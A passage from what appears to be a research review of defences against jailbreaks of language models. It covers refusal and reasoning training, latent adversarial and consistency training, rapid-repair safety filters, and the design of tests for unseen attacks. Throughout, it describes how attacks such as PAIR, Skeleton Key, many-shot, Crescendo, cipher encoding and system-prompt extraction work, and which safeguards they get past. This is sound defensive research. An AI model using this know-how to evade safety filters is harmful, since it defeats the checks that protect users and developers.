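After training on the larger set of refusals, the model was safer on plain requests and past-tense requests, but the other three attacks succeeded more often. Persuasion succeeded on only four more of 50 prompts. Jailbreak templates succeeded on 28 more of 200, which is harder to attribute to chance. The 70-billion-parameter model showed a similar increase for templates, from 55% to 70%, but it resisted the other three attacks better with more data.

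So adding examples of undisguised requests does not reliably help against disguised ones. But the number of helpful requests grew twelvefold while the number of harmful ones grew about sixfold, which cut the harmful share from 24% to 14%. In the past-tense experiment, resistance was weaker when attack examples made up a smaller share of the data. The extra helpful data may therefore explain some of the damage.

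To explain the failure, Wang and colleagues borrow an inequality from the theory of domain adaptation, which deals with learners that train on one kind of data and meet another. In informal terms,

error on new attacks ≤ error on training prompts + distance between the two + λ.

The distance is between the model's internal representations of the training prompts and of the new attacks, and λ is an error that no model of the same kind could avoid. Training on more plain requests can shrink the first term, but the second stays large if a jailbreak's activations lie far from those of the plain request. A plot of the refusal-trained model's activations fits this account. Plain harmful requests were separate from helpful ones, but disguised requests were mixed in with the helpful ones, much as successful jailbreaks moved into the safe cluster in Jain and colleagues' small models.

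The inequality gives an upper bound on the error, so the model may fail when the distance is large, but it won't necessarily. It suggests two ways to protect a model against attacks the developer has no examples of. The developer can add training data closer to those attacks, which is the argument for varying the attack types, or change how the model represents the prompts already in the training data.

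### Attacking the activations

A developer can try to change those representations without writing new jailbreaks, by attacking the activations directly. This is latent adversarial training. For a harmful request x with activations h(x) at some layer, the aim is

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(h(x) + δ, safe answer) ].

This is the usual adversarial training objective, except that δ changes the activations by a distance of at most ε. No one needs to find words that would produce the change.

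The method assumes that an unseen disguise affects the chosen layer in about the same way as some change of size ε or less. If so, one procedure covers role-play, ciphers and attacks that no one has thought of. It does not cover a disguise that moves the activations further than ε. Some of the changes used in training may also correspond to no possible prompt, or may make a harmful request resemble a harmless one. Training a model to refuse in those cases could increase over-refusal.

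A related method, representation rerouting, uses training to push the internal states associated with harmful content away from their original values, so that the model can no longer coherently continue a harmful answer it has started. This method depends less on the prompt and relies instead on the assumption that harmful answers involve recognisable internal states, however the request was disguised.

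Wang and colleagues tested two published models, one trained with rerouting and the other with latent adversarial training, both built on the chat version of Llama 3 8B. Before this training, past-tense attacks succeeded 21% of the time and persuasion attacks 32%. After rerouting, the rates were 2% and 4%, and after latent adversarial training both were 2%. The samples were small, at 100 and 50 prompts. The published models were also trained on different data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the data. Wang and colleagues measured usefulness only with tests of coding, mathematics and tool use, which contain few prompts that an over-cautious model would refuse.

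### Teaching a model to reason about the request

The reasoning columns in the table above come from Wang and colleagues' own method, Safety Reasoning with Guidelines. They gave GPT-4o each harmful request together with instructions to think in steps, criticise its own reasoning, score how safe that reasoning was from 0 to 1, and let the score decide the final answer. They kept the responses that followed the instructions and ended in a refusal. They then removed the instructions from the prompts and trained the model on

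minimise over θ: E[ −log p(reasoning, answer | request) ].

The model thereby learns to reason in this way without anyone asking it to, and the user sees only the final answer.

This method gave a lower attack success rate with 800 harmful requests than refusal training did with 5,000, on all four jailbreaks and for both sizes of Llama. GPT-4o wrote the training answers for both, which makes the comparison fairer than most. But this method's reasoning examples are much longer, so each one contains more of GPT-4o's judgement about what is harmful.

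The kind of reasoning also mattered. With the small training set, jailbreak templates succeeded 30.0% of the time when the model had learned only to think in steps, hardly better than the 31.5% after refusal training. Adding self-criticism and scores reduced the rate to 11.0%, but some of these models gave their own reasoning a safety score of 0.0 and still answered the request. When the training also required them to check the score before answering, the rate fell to 4.5%.

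Reasoning training on the small set did not help every model. Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, answered 39.0% of plain harmful requests after reasoning training and 30.5% after refusal training. On the large set, the two methods were about equal on plain requests, and reasoning training was far better against jailbreaks.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024) trained models to reason about written safety policies before answering, and Answer-Then-Check later applied a similar idea to draft answers. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes reasoning about safety policies as promising against both jailbreaks and over-refusal. It identifies the training data as the main obstacle, because paying people to write it is expensive and a single language model can misread the policies or contradict itself.

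AIDSAFE uses several copies of a language model to prepare each example. The first copy lists the user's possible intentions, both innocent and malicious. The next writes reasoning and an answer, guided by five written policies. Two copies then take turns correcting the result until one agrees with the other or they reach a limit. A last copy removes reasoning that is repetitive, deceptive or conflicts with the policies.

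Kumarage and colleagues did this for 5,000 harmful requests and 5,000 general ones, none of them a jailbreak, and used 90% of the results to train two open 7-billion-parameter models. For comparison, they trained the same models on the safe answers that came with the original datasets. The test combined more than 300 harmful requests with 12 jailbreak templates. The table also shows over-refusal and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

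| Model and training | Safe replies to jailbreaks | Over-refusal | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, original | 51.1% | 1.2% | 35.4% |
| Mistral 7B, ordinary safe answers | 67.0% | 12.4% | 31.4% |
| Mistral 7B, AIDSAFE | 94.0% | 8.2% | 34.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 72.8% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary safe answers | 59.5% | 2.0% | 55.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, AIDSAFE | 95.4% | 6.4% | 60.5% |

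Both kinds of training used the same number of requests and no attacks, so the large differences come from the answers. Ordinary safe answers made Qwen, which already had safety training, easier to jailbreak. The reasoning in AIDSAFE's answers may not explain all of their advantage, because a much larger model wrote them. Qwen improved with AIDSAFE's answers but lost 15 points on MMLU and refused more harmless requests.

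The discussion between copies seems to have mainly reduced over-refusal. When one copy wrote the reasoning and answer in a single pass, the trained models were about as safe but refused harmless requests much more often. Kumarage and colleagues think these models had learned an incomplete, superficial version of the policies.

### Matching the reply to the plain request

Many models refuse a harmful request when it is plain but answer it when it is disguised. Consistency training pairs the two versions and trains the model to respond to the disguised one as it would to the plain one. The first section compares two such methods. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model writes replies to the plain requests, then learns to give those same replies to the disguised ones. ACT trains the model to match its activations on the text that both versions share.

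Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that fixed replies encourage memorisation. In their method, the student (the copy in training) reads the disguised request and writes its own reply. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, reads the plain request and works out how likely it would have been to write the same words. For each token y_t of the reply, the training signal is

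δ_t = log p_student(y_t | disguised request, earlier tokens) − log p_teacher(y_t | plain request, earlier tokens).

Suppose the student opens with "Sure", which it gave a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gave 0.01. Then δ is log 60, or about 4.1, and training makes that opening less likely. If the student opens with "Sorry", which it gave 0.3 and the teacher gave 0.95, δ is about −1.2 and training makes that opening more likely. The student writes new replies at every step, so it gets feedback on its current mistakes.

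The training data paired 100 harmful requests from HarmBench with jailbroken versions that PAIR had produced. PAIR is usually counted as one attack type. The first test used 100 other requests in the same format, so it measured resistance to new examples of a familiar type. Attacks succeeded 32% to 38% of the time against the three original models, at most 1% against the on-policy versions, and at most 4% against the BCT versions.

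In the second, much harder test, the team used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against each defended model, rewarding it for getting harmful answers. They then tested it on requests kept out of training. This attack succeeded 97% of the time against the original models and about 1% or less after on-policy training. For BCT, the results section gives an average success rate of 5%, but the abstract gives a defence rate of 87%, which would mean a success rate of 13%. On either figure, the on-policy method did better, though both methods trained on the same 100 requests.

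This attacker adapted to each finished defence, but it wrote its attacks in prose, as PAIR does, so the result doesn't extend to ciphers or suffixes. It also had a limited number of training steps, and an attacker that learns from its successes learns little when the target refuses almost everything. The 99% defence rate may be partly due to the attacker's lack of early successes.

The training data had no harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, so a model could meet the objective by refusing anything written in that style. Something like this may have happened to gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, when it was trained with BCT. Han and colleagues found that it refused far more harmless requests than the on-policy version did, and its accuracy on three general tests fell below 10%. The on-policy version kept much more of its ability.

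### How hard the tests were

One could object to all these results that the unseen attacks were too weak to reveal a need for variety, or that the models had in effect seen them before. Good evidence supports both objections.

Before any additional training, the chat version of Llama 3 8B resisted every Self Cipher prompt in Wang and colleagues' test and all but 2% of the popular jailbreak templates. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, after it had learned to refuse 5,000 plain requests, failed on 58.0% of the Self Cipher prompts and 45.5% of the templates. Meta's safety training, which presumably covered many kinds of attack, most likely explains the difference. A defence that starts from a chat model may benefit from the jailbreaks Meta used even if it uses none itself. AttentionSwitch started from five chat models, which rejected 71% of the attacks without any defence. On-policy consistency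 training depends on the original model even more directly, because the student has a refusal to copy only if the teacher refuses the plain request.

Safety Reasoning with Guidelines is less open to this objection because Wang and colleagues started from base models. However, the training answers came from GPT-4o, which has had safety training. Popular jailbreak templates also circulated online, so the base models' pretraining data may have included them.

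The choice of attacks also makes some of the averages look better. Of the nine kinds of prompt in the AttentionSwitch test, six use search algorithms to find strings of tokens, so two-thirds of the average depends on attacks that work in similar ways. Several of the attacks were weak even without a defence in place. Undefended, Llama 3.1 8B rejected 90.6% of the GCG attacks and 97.5% of those from another search method. Human-written jailbreaks and PAIR were harder to resist, but together they make up only two-ninths of the average.

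Obidov and colleagues also ran PAIR as an adaptive attack, letting it revise its prompts in response to the defended model. They used the version of AttentionSwitch trained on 15 plain requests. The table shows how many PAIR attacks each model rejected.

| Model | No defence | Defended, fixed PAIR prompts | Defended, adaptive PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% | 98.3% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 37.9% | 84.7% | 72.3% |
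| OpenChat 3.5 7B | 30.2% | 89.4% | 75.3% |
| Vicuna 13B | 47.2% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.9% | 97.5% | 89.4% |

On average, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 6% to 18%. For Llama, the defence seemed to remove nearly all the danger from fixed prompts, but it raised the rejection rate against an adaptive attacker by only 7 points. The other four models kept most of their improvement.

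Safety Reasoning with Guidelines did worse against PAIR. Wang and colleagues allowed at least 60 attempts per request and counted the attack as successful if any attempt worked. PAIR succeeded on 68% of requests against the 8-billion-parameter model and 58% against the larger one, compared with 96% and 94% after refusal training. Most of the successful attacks relied on invented roles or scenarios, so the team added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to stay alert to harm in virtual situations. PAIR's success rates against the two reasoning-trained models fell to 14% and 4%, but PAIR was no longer an unseen attack type, because the team had based the sentence on its attacks. The same sentence did nothing for the smaller refusal-trained model and lowered the larger one's rate only to 84%, which suggests that a model must learn to reason about requests before it can use such advice.

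Adaptive attacks, which are adjusted in response to the defence, have broken many published defences that did well on fixed tests. Training on a wider range of attacks might help most against adaptive attacks, but the AttentionSwitch experiments did not test this. Obidov and colleagues ran their adaptive attacks only on models trained on plain requests, not on models trained on the mixture. Training on plain requests worked as well as training on the mixture against fixed prompts, but no one has shown that this also holds against adaptive attacks.

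## Safety filters and rapid repair after a new attack

Most of the defences described so far change how the chat model responds, so a developer who learns of a new attack has to retrain the model. But the developer can update a safety filter without changing the model. If updates are quick enough, the developer may not need to cover every attack type in advance.

### Why filters are quicker to retrain

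A chat model has many uses, and new safety training can damage any of them, so the developer has to retest them all before release. A filter only sorts text into allowed and blocked, so after retraining it, the developer mainly has to check how many attacks it catches and how many harmless prompts it blocks. A filter can also be much smaller than the model it protects. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 1.7 billion parameters that the Chinese company Sangfor runs commercially.

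Suppose a new attack obtains r harmful answers a day. Before the developer stops it, the attack will obtain

harmful answers = r × (days to notice + days to repair).

If an attack produces ten harmful answers a day and the developer takes five days to notice it, a one-day filter repair limits the total to 60, while a 90-day wait for a new model allows 950. Training on that attack type in advance would have prevented all of them, so fast repair greatly reduces the value of training in advance. But if the developer takes 60 days to notice, even the one-day repair comes after 610 harmful answers.

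### Repair from one example

Peng and colleagues used six attack strategies to test their proposal of responding quickly to new jailbreaks. They trained the filter on one form of each strategy and kept a changed form for testing.

| Strategy | Form used in training | Variant used only in testing |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model writes and revises the prompt | Adds translated words, misspellings and random characters |
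| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a LaTeX table or Python script | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks for a warning label instead of a refusal | Also dictates how the reply begins |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Approaches the request over several turns | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Uses a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes | Uses Morse code |

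The training set and the two test sets each used a different 100 harmful requests. The team protected three chat models, including GPT-4o, with Meta's Llama Guard 2 filter. For each attack strategy, Llama 3.1 70B received one successful attack, summarized how it worked, and tried 1,000 times to apply the same trick to other harmful requests.

The team compared five ways to use the resulting examples. The most successful was to fine-tune the filter on them and an equal number of harmless prompts. Another had a language model write text patterns that match known attacks. A third trained a simple classifier on prompt embeddings. The remaining two trained neither the filter nor the chat model. One showed the filter the five known attacks most similar to each new prompt, and the other added a reminder of the model's principles to the prompt.

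After one observed example of each strategy, fine-tuning cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the observed forms and more than 15-fold on the variants. Text patterns cut it more than 15-fold on the observed forms but lost much more of their effect on the variants than fine-tuning did, probably because a pattern matches particular wording.

All five defences refused somewhat more harmless prompts than before, and the fine-tuned filter had the smallest increase. The harmless prompts for training and testing both came from WildChat, the collection of real conversations, so the increase could be larger on other kinds of traffic.

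The variants also closely resemble the attacks in the training set. For example, Morse code is a new cipher, but the filter had already trained on two others. The benchmark contains no attacks outside these six strategies, so the 15-fold reduction doesn't show how well the repair would work against an unrelated attack.

### More examples of the same attacks

Peng and colleagues also varied the number of generated examples. They kept one observed attack per strategy and made between zero and 1,000 attempts to generate more. When a set was smaller than the full one, they repeated its examples until the sizes matched. Egida's test of volume lacked this control.

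The fine-tuned filter's average attack success rate over the observed forms and the variants was 12% with no generated examples and about 1.3% with the full set. The team added no new strategy and kept the amount of training the same, so the result is good evidence that more distinct examples of known attack types can help a great deal. Some of the benefit may have come from the wider range of harmful requests, because the generator applied each trick to many of them.

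How much extra generated examples helped depended on the defence. They roughly halved attack success rates against text patterns and the embedding classifier. Adding a reminder to the prompt worked better than fine-tuning when there were no generated examples, but it hardly improved as more were added.

The generator's ability mattered less. The generators ranged from 8 to 405 billion parameters, and replacing the weakest with the strongest cut the attack success rate against the fine-tuned filter by about 40%, though the rate did not fall steadily with each step up. The other defences gained little from a stronger generator.

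Some of the generated examples were poor. For example, when the team asked for a Skeleton Key attack about making a bomb, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a request for a community warning device made from household items. Training the filter to block such a prompt could increase over-refusal.

A small number of real examples has also been enough in other settings. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested detectors for models that accept both images and text. The detectors failed to detect a multi-turn attack without examples of it, but improved sharply with 5 to 10 examples and remained reliable on the original test data. The researchers consider this attack relatively close to the training data, so a less similar attack might require more examples.

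### Noticing an unfamiliar attack

Rapid repair can't begin until someone or something notices the attack. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate that step in *AdaptiveGuard*. They started from the premise that filters have the same weakness as refusal training. In their test, Meta's LlamaGuard-8B blocked 72% of plain harmful requests but only 12% of the same requests encoded in Base64.

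AdaptiveGuard is a filter built on GPT-2, a language model with 137 million parameters. Besides classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, it measures how unusual each prompt is. For a prompt x with internal representation f(x), the distance to class c (safe or unsafe) is

d_c(x) = √[ (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) ],

where μ_c is the average representation of training prompts in that class and Σ is a matrix that describes how the representations normally vary. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to a difference in a direction where ordinary prompts hardly vary. If x is far from both averages, the filter flags it as unfamiliar. The best threshold was the distance that 99% of the training prompts fell below.

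Yang and colleagues tested the detector on 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, both safe and unsafe. It found 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. The attacks may have been partly familiar, because the team used 17,176 prompts from a jailbreak collection to teach the detector what unusual prompts look like. They also limited the ordinary training prompts to fewer than 100 characters. Many jailbreaks are much longer, so the detector may have relied partly on length.

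Half of the prompts in the test were attacks, so the measured precision is higher than it would be in real use. The figures imply that the detector flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were a new attack, then among 100,000 prompts the detector would flag about 96 attacks and 3,500 ordinary prompts, and the developer would still have to tell them apart.

### Updating without forgetting

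After detection, AdaptiveGuard trains on one flagged attack at a time. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones fixed. In tests on 50 held-out prompts of each attack type, AdaptiveGuard reached its best blocking rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for LlamaGuard. Fixed templates such as AIM took two updates. Base64 and requests in Zulu took longer, and the slowest of the ten types took 38.

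Two examples can be enough for a template because most of the wording stays the same between attacks. Unlike Peng and colleagues, the team did not test altered versions, so a rewritten template might get through again.

A filter can also forget what it knew before an update. Yang and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe prompts that the filter catches (recall) with the share of its alarms that are correct (precision):

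F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On the 954 ordinary prompts, AdaptiveGuard's median score after the updates was 85%, almost unchanged, while the larger LlamaGuard scored 80%. AdaptiveGuard blocked every test attack when the team updated all of its weights instead of using LoRA, but its score on ordinary prompts was 80%.

Full retraining may have produced a filter that blocks almost everything, despite its F1 score of 80% on ordinary prompts. These prompts include 640 unsafe ones and 314 safe ones. If the F1 score refers to the unsafe class, a filter that blocked all 954 would also score 80%, with 100% recall and 67% precision. The updates contained only attacks, so nothing in them discouraged blocking safe prompts. Yang and colleagues report no separate false-alarm rate after the updates, and false alarms could have increased somewhat even where the F1 score stayed at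 85%.

They also updated a single copy of the filter on all ten attack types in turn and got a blocking rate of 100% for each. They conclude that the filter can still block earlier attacks after later updates. But they describe testing each update on the attack it had just trained on, and a filter could pass that test even if it no longer blocked the earlier attacks.

### A filter that retrains in production

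Sangfor's system combines detection, generation and retraining. When its security staff confirm a new jailbreak technique, they supply a description and at least 30 examples. Language models turn this material into rewriting rules, then apply the rules to plain harmful and harmless requests from the company's own collection. Each round produces about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless.

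Ming and colleagues vary the requests as well as the wording. A second program rejects a batch unless the new technique appears in all ten of the company's harm categories. It also requires 20% to 30% of the harmless examples to be borderline, so that the filter doesn't just learn to block the new style. The program then tests the current filter on the batch and gives more weight to whichever kind of mistake the filter makes, missing attacks or blocking harmless prompts. When the team reversed this weighting, the retrained filter did worse.

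Ming and colleagues, some of whom work at Sangfor, report that the system adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. That is about seven a month, compared with three or four before.

The Sangfor filter also outperformed fixed filters of up to 9 billion parameters on six new threats. Because it had trained on those threats, the comparison shows the value of having examples but gives little evidence of how the filter would handle a threat it had not trained on.

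### Covering attacks in advance

Anthropic's filters, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), rely more on covering attacks in advance. The researchers chose filters partly because training the chat model on successful attacks had not generalised reliably in their early experiments, for example from ordinary text to code.

The "constitution" is a written list of harmful and harmless subjects. For a filter against chemical weapons, the harmful list includes obtaining restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking. A language model without safety training writes requests on every subject, then harmful and harmless answers. The team removes accidental refusals and transforms the remaining text, for example by translating it, paraphrasing it, applying known jailbreak techniques or combining these methods.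 One filter trains on the requests and another on the answers.

The team tested variety and volume separately. They trained filters on different-sized subsets of the data, and larger subsets substantially improved detection at a fixed false-alarm rate. They also varied the number of transformations while holding the training data at a quarter of the full amount, and more transformations generally improved detection.

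The second test comes close to comparing numbers of attack types at a fixed budget, and its result favours variety. But the transformations include translation and paraphrase, so not all of them are separate attack types. The result may also depend on which transformations the team added, because one that resembles a test attack could help more than several that don't. The two tests also don't show how much extra data would help as much as one more transformation.

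The tests included 5,681 attack attempts that used techniques and transformations absent from the training augmentation. Filters on answers did better on these than on familiar attacks. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar prompts did not necessarily produce unfamiliar answers, and that some of the attacks made the model's answers worse and therefore more suspicious. Results from the filter on prompts are a better measure of how well training carries over to new disguises.

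With both filters in place, more than 95% of held-out attacks failed, up from 14% without them. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, but the filters wrongly flagged 26% of a set of difficult chemistry questions.

Variety in the harmless data also improved the filters. Including examples from the harmless list improved detection by more than 40%, and removing any of the list's three groups of subjects made the filters worse. A filter that can recognize harmless prompts gives them low scores, so the developer can set a stricter threshold that catches more attacks without blocking those prompts.

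More examples did not always help. For an early version, the team also had a language model write new attacks from descriptions of known techniques, which improved the filters. They left such data out of the later version because the supposedly harmless examples were too similar to the harmful ones and interfered with training.

*DARWIN* (2026) keeps updating the attack generator and continuously trains the filter on the new attacks. The filter caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe prompts across nine benchmarks, more than any other filter in the comparison. This figure doesn't account for false alarms, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attack variety because the filters were trained on different data.

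### Changing what the filter can check

Some weaknesses are hard to fix by adding either more attack types or more examples to the training data. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found attacks that worked because one filter checked only the prompt and the other only the answer. A filter that checks only the answer can miss harmful content in coded language when the code was set up in the prompt.

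Their successor system checks the answer together with the prompt, using the existing prompt filter without any special training. In tests with human attackers, the rate of serious vulnerabilities fell by about half, from about 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand queries. These rates are based on only 13 vulnerabilities in the old system and two in the new one.

The successor also uses a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the chat model's activations as the model writes. The team trained the probe on about a quarter of the data and found that adding more did not improve it. The previous year's larger filters had kept improving with more data, so the useful number of examples probably depends on how much the classifier can learn. Together, the probe and a separate filter caught more attacks than either did alone, even though both were trained on the same kind of data.

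In a month-long trial on real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues did not publish a test that separates the effect of their training data's variety from the effect of its volume.

### The limits of repair

Each repair can make the filter block more harmless prompts. If a service receives a million harmless prompts a day and each update adds 0.02 percentage points to the share it refuses, 14 updates will block another 2,800 a day. The developer can raise the threshold for blocking to prevent this, but the filter may then miss attacks that it used to catch. Every update therefore needs a test on old attacks and on harmless prompts, including some in the style of the new attack.

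Attackers can also interfere with the repair. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that an attacker who corrupted 1% of the training examples could make the retrained filter miss 87% of harmful requests designed to exploit the corruption.

Developers can't add an attack to the training set until they notice it, and public jailbreaks are easier to find than private ones. Sangfor's automatic search for new kinds of harmful content alerts staff only when it finds a cluster of at least 30 similar conversations, so someone who uses a method five times could escape it.

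Rapid repair comes only after an attack has succeeded, so Peng and colleagues think it suits cases where each failure does little harm, or where an attacker needs long access to a jailbroken model to do serious damage. They warn against relying on rapid response alone where a single answer could be enough to do that damage. In those cases, the developer also needs a defence that works the first time an attack appears.

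## How to test resistance to attacks not seen in training

A developer who needs a defence to stop new attacks has to test it on attacks that were not in its training data. Most of the studies above include such a test, but their definitions of "unseen" range from a new request in a familiar template to a method absent from training. An easy test can make a narrow training set look as good as a varied one, because a model that has learned to recognise only a few types of attack may still pass.

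### Five kinds of unseen attack

The table lists five test designs in order of how little chance they give the developer to prepare.

| What is new in the test | How training could still have covered it |
|---|---|
| The harmful requests, with known attack types | The disguises are the same |
| One attack type | Close relatives of the type remain in training |
| A whole family of attack types | Different families can share an obvious cue |
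| Attacks published after training | Many new attacks reuse old tricks |
| Attacks written privately for the test | The writers know the published attacks |

Testing a model on new requests that use attack types from its training can reveal whether it has memorised particular requests. But the model can pass by refusing everything written in a familiar style, so the test also needs harmless requests in that style.

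Holding out one attack type often leaves a close variant in the training data, as with TAP and PAIR in the Answer-Then-Check study. Egida's split holds out topics as well as attack styles, but versions of ReNeLLM appear in both the training and test sets. A tester can measure the effect of these variants by removing them from training too and checking whether the attack success rate rises.

Holding out a whole family of attacks removes every attack that the chosen classification scheme puts in that family, but published schemes group attacks differently, so similar attacks may remain in the training data. One language model may also have written the prompts for several families and left its phrasing in all of them. If the experiment starts from a chat model, the original developer may have already trained it on the held-out family.

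Testing with attacks published after training avoids arguments about which attacks belong to the same family. The attacks need to be newer than every part of the system, including its pretraining, safety training and filters. Even then, an attack may have circulated on forums for months before a paper described it, and the harmful requests are often old because many testers take them from public benchmarks. Later models also need to be tested with newer attacks, because they can train on the published ones.

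Privately written attacks remain useful as tests for longer, provided they stay private. A tester who sends them to a commercial model also gives them to the company that runs it. Keeping them secret also means other researchers can't check whether the prompts are really harmful.

A private prompt may be weak even though it is unfamiliar to the model, and a well-known method may still work on most requests. All five designs are also fixed tests, and an attacker who adapts to the model's defenses is harder to resist.

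### Four families with the same habit

A test on held-out attack families can be easy if all the families behave alike. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector, AdvGuard, that shows how this can happen. AdvGuard detects attempts to extract a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company gives it, and the team states that it is not a general jailbreak detector.

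Many attacks of this kind send a series of queries, each rewording an earlier one. AdvGuard embeds each query and links it to the most similar earlier query in the session if their cosine similarity is above a threshold, so a long run of rewordings forms a large linked group. A graph neural network then classifies the group as an attack or as harmless. The network receives the similarity scores and the pattern of links, but none of the words.

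The team trained this classifier on three attack families and tested it on a fourth, and repeated the process until each family had been held out. Each round used about 2,000 test graphs, half of them harmless. Average recall was 99.98%, the lowest was 99.90%, and there were no false alarms.

One of the four attack families paraphrases, one optimises the text, one uses a trained agent and one mutates existing prompts. But all four tend to send many similar queries, and the classifier's only input is the similarity between queries. In another of the team's experiments, adding up the similarity scores in each group and flagging the outliers, with no neural network, caught at least 99.7% of attack queries mixed into ordinary conversations, with false-alarm rates between 0% and 6.7%. This suggests that similarity is an obvious cue, and that holding out one family from training removes little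 that the detector needs.

Relying on a cue that attacks share is reasonable as long as attackers can't easily avoid it. But someone who obtains the system prompt in a single query leaves no such cue, and AdvGuard's graph check starts only when a group has 30 queries. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that very short sessions may escape early detection, though a separate part of AdvGuard checks each query's wording.

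Jailbreak testers can look for similar cues by training a crude classifier on a superficial feature, such as prompt length or the share of unusual characters. If it recognises the held-out family of attacks, a sophisticated defence's success on that family is weak evidence that it resists unfamiliar attacks. AdaptiveGuard's test of unfamiliar jailbreaks might have failed this check, since its ordinary training prompts were all under 100 characters.

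### Old filters and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared how ten openly available safety filters handled 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new prompts written for the study. The new prompts mostly used professional or emotional framing, such as claiming to be for a security test or a student's thesis. The table shows how often five of the filters made the decision Young had labelled correct.

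| Filter | Public prompts | New prompts | Harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 88.0% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |

Qwen3Guard, the best filter on public prompts, scored 57.2 percentage points lower on the new ones. The public set apparently includes about 500 harmless conversations, so the public score also reflects how the filter handles harmless content. This makes little difference to the comparison for Qwen3Guard, because the overall figures imply that it caught about 90% of the public attacks. The dataset sizes are slightly uncertain because the listed sources add up to 1,545 prompts instead of 1,445.

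The labels are a bigger problem. Young labels 135 of the 145 new prompts as ones a filter should refuse, but several of the printed examples look harmless. In one, a customer asks for a late refund because of a death in the family. Another asks how a company detects gradual wear in its machinery. A filter trained to catch weapons and fraud could reasonably allow both, and the study would probably count that as two errors. The annotators could have applied a stricter policy than the filters' developers did, even though Young reports strong agreement among them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement).

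Young suggests that the filters' training data may have included the public prompts, but notes that the results can't prove it. This is plausible because many of the public jailbreaks date from 2022 and 2023. But the new prompts are also less explicit than the public ones, which would make them harder to detect even for a filter that had seen neither set. The 57-point fall combines the effects of unfamiliarity, subtlety and disputed labels.

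A filter can have a small gap between its scores on public and new prompts because it does badly on both. This is largely why Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B has a gap of only 6.5 points. It scored 49.7% on the new prompts, about what a coin toss would achieve, yet it would be selected under Young's recommendation to judge filters mainly by how well they generalise and favour those with the smallest gap. High scores on the new prompts can also mislead, since nearly all of these prompts call for refusal and a filter that blocked everything would score 93%. The two filters that scored best on them also blocked the most harmless prompts, more than a third in each case, so at least some of their apparent generalisation is a greater tendency to block any prompt.

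### Two attack families, two different winners

A defence can also look strong because the tester happened to choose an attack that it blocks well. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with weak safety training, using 100 harmful requests. Each safeguard was tested separately against two kinds of attack. One was a genetic search that combined sentences from a fixed pool of 30, placed them before the request and kept the most promising combinations. In the other, a language model read the target's reply and rewrote its own prompt.

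The table shows attack success rates for four of the safeguards. The guard classifier is a separate model with 8 billion parameters that checks prompts and answers. The likelihood filter blocks text to which the chat model assigns a low probability. The perturbation method sends several slightly garbled copies of the prompt and takes a vote, and the refusal reminder is an instruction added to the system prompt.

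| Safeguard | Genetic search | Rewriting by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% |
| Perturbation and vote | 65% | 19% |
| Refusal reminder | 75% | 7% |

The guard classifier was by far the best defence against the genetic search, but it was barely better than no safeguard against rewriting. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that about 81% of rewriting attacks failed with the classifier, compared with 78% without it. The refusal reminder was useless against the genetic search, but rewriting attacks succeeded least often against it.

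The genetic search tried a median of 720 prompts per request, and the rewriting attack only 24. The smaller budget may explain why rewriting did worse against the other safeguards and the undefended model, but it can't explain why rewriting did better against the guard classifier. The researchers attribute that result to the attacker model rewriting the harmful request until it reads as harmless, whereas the genetic search leaves the request intact and surrounds it with sentences typical of jailbreaks.

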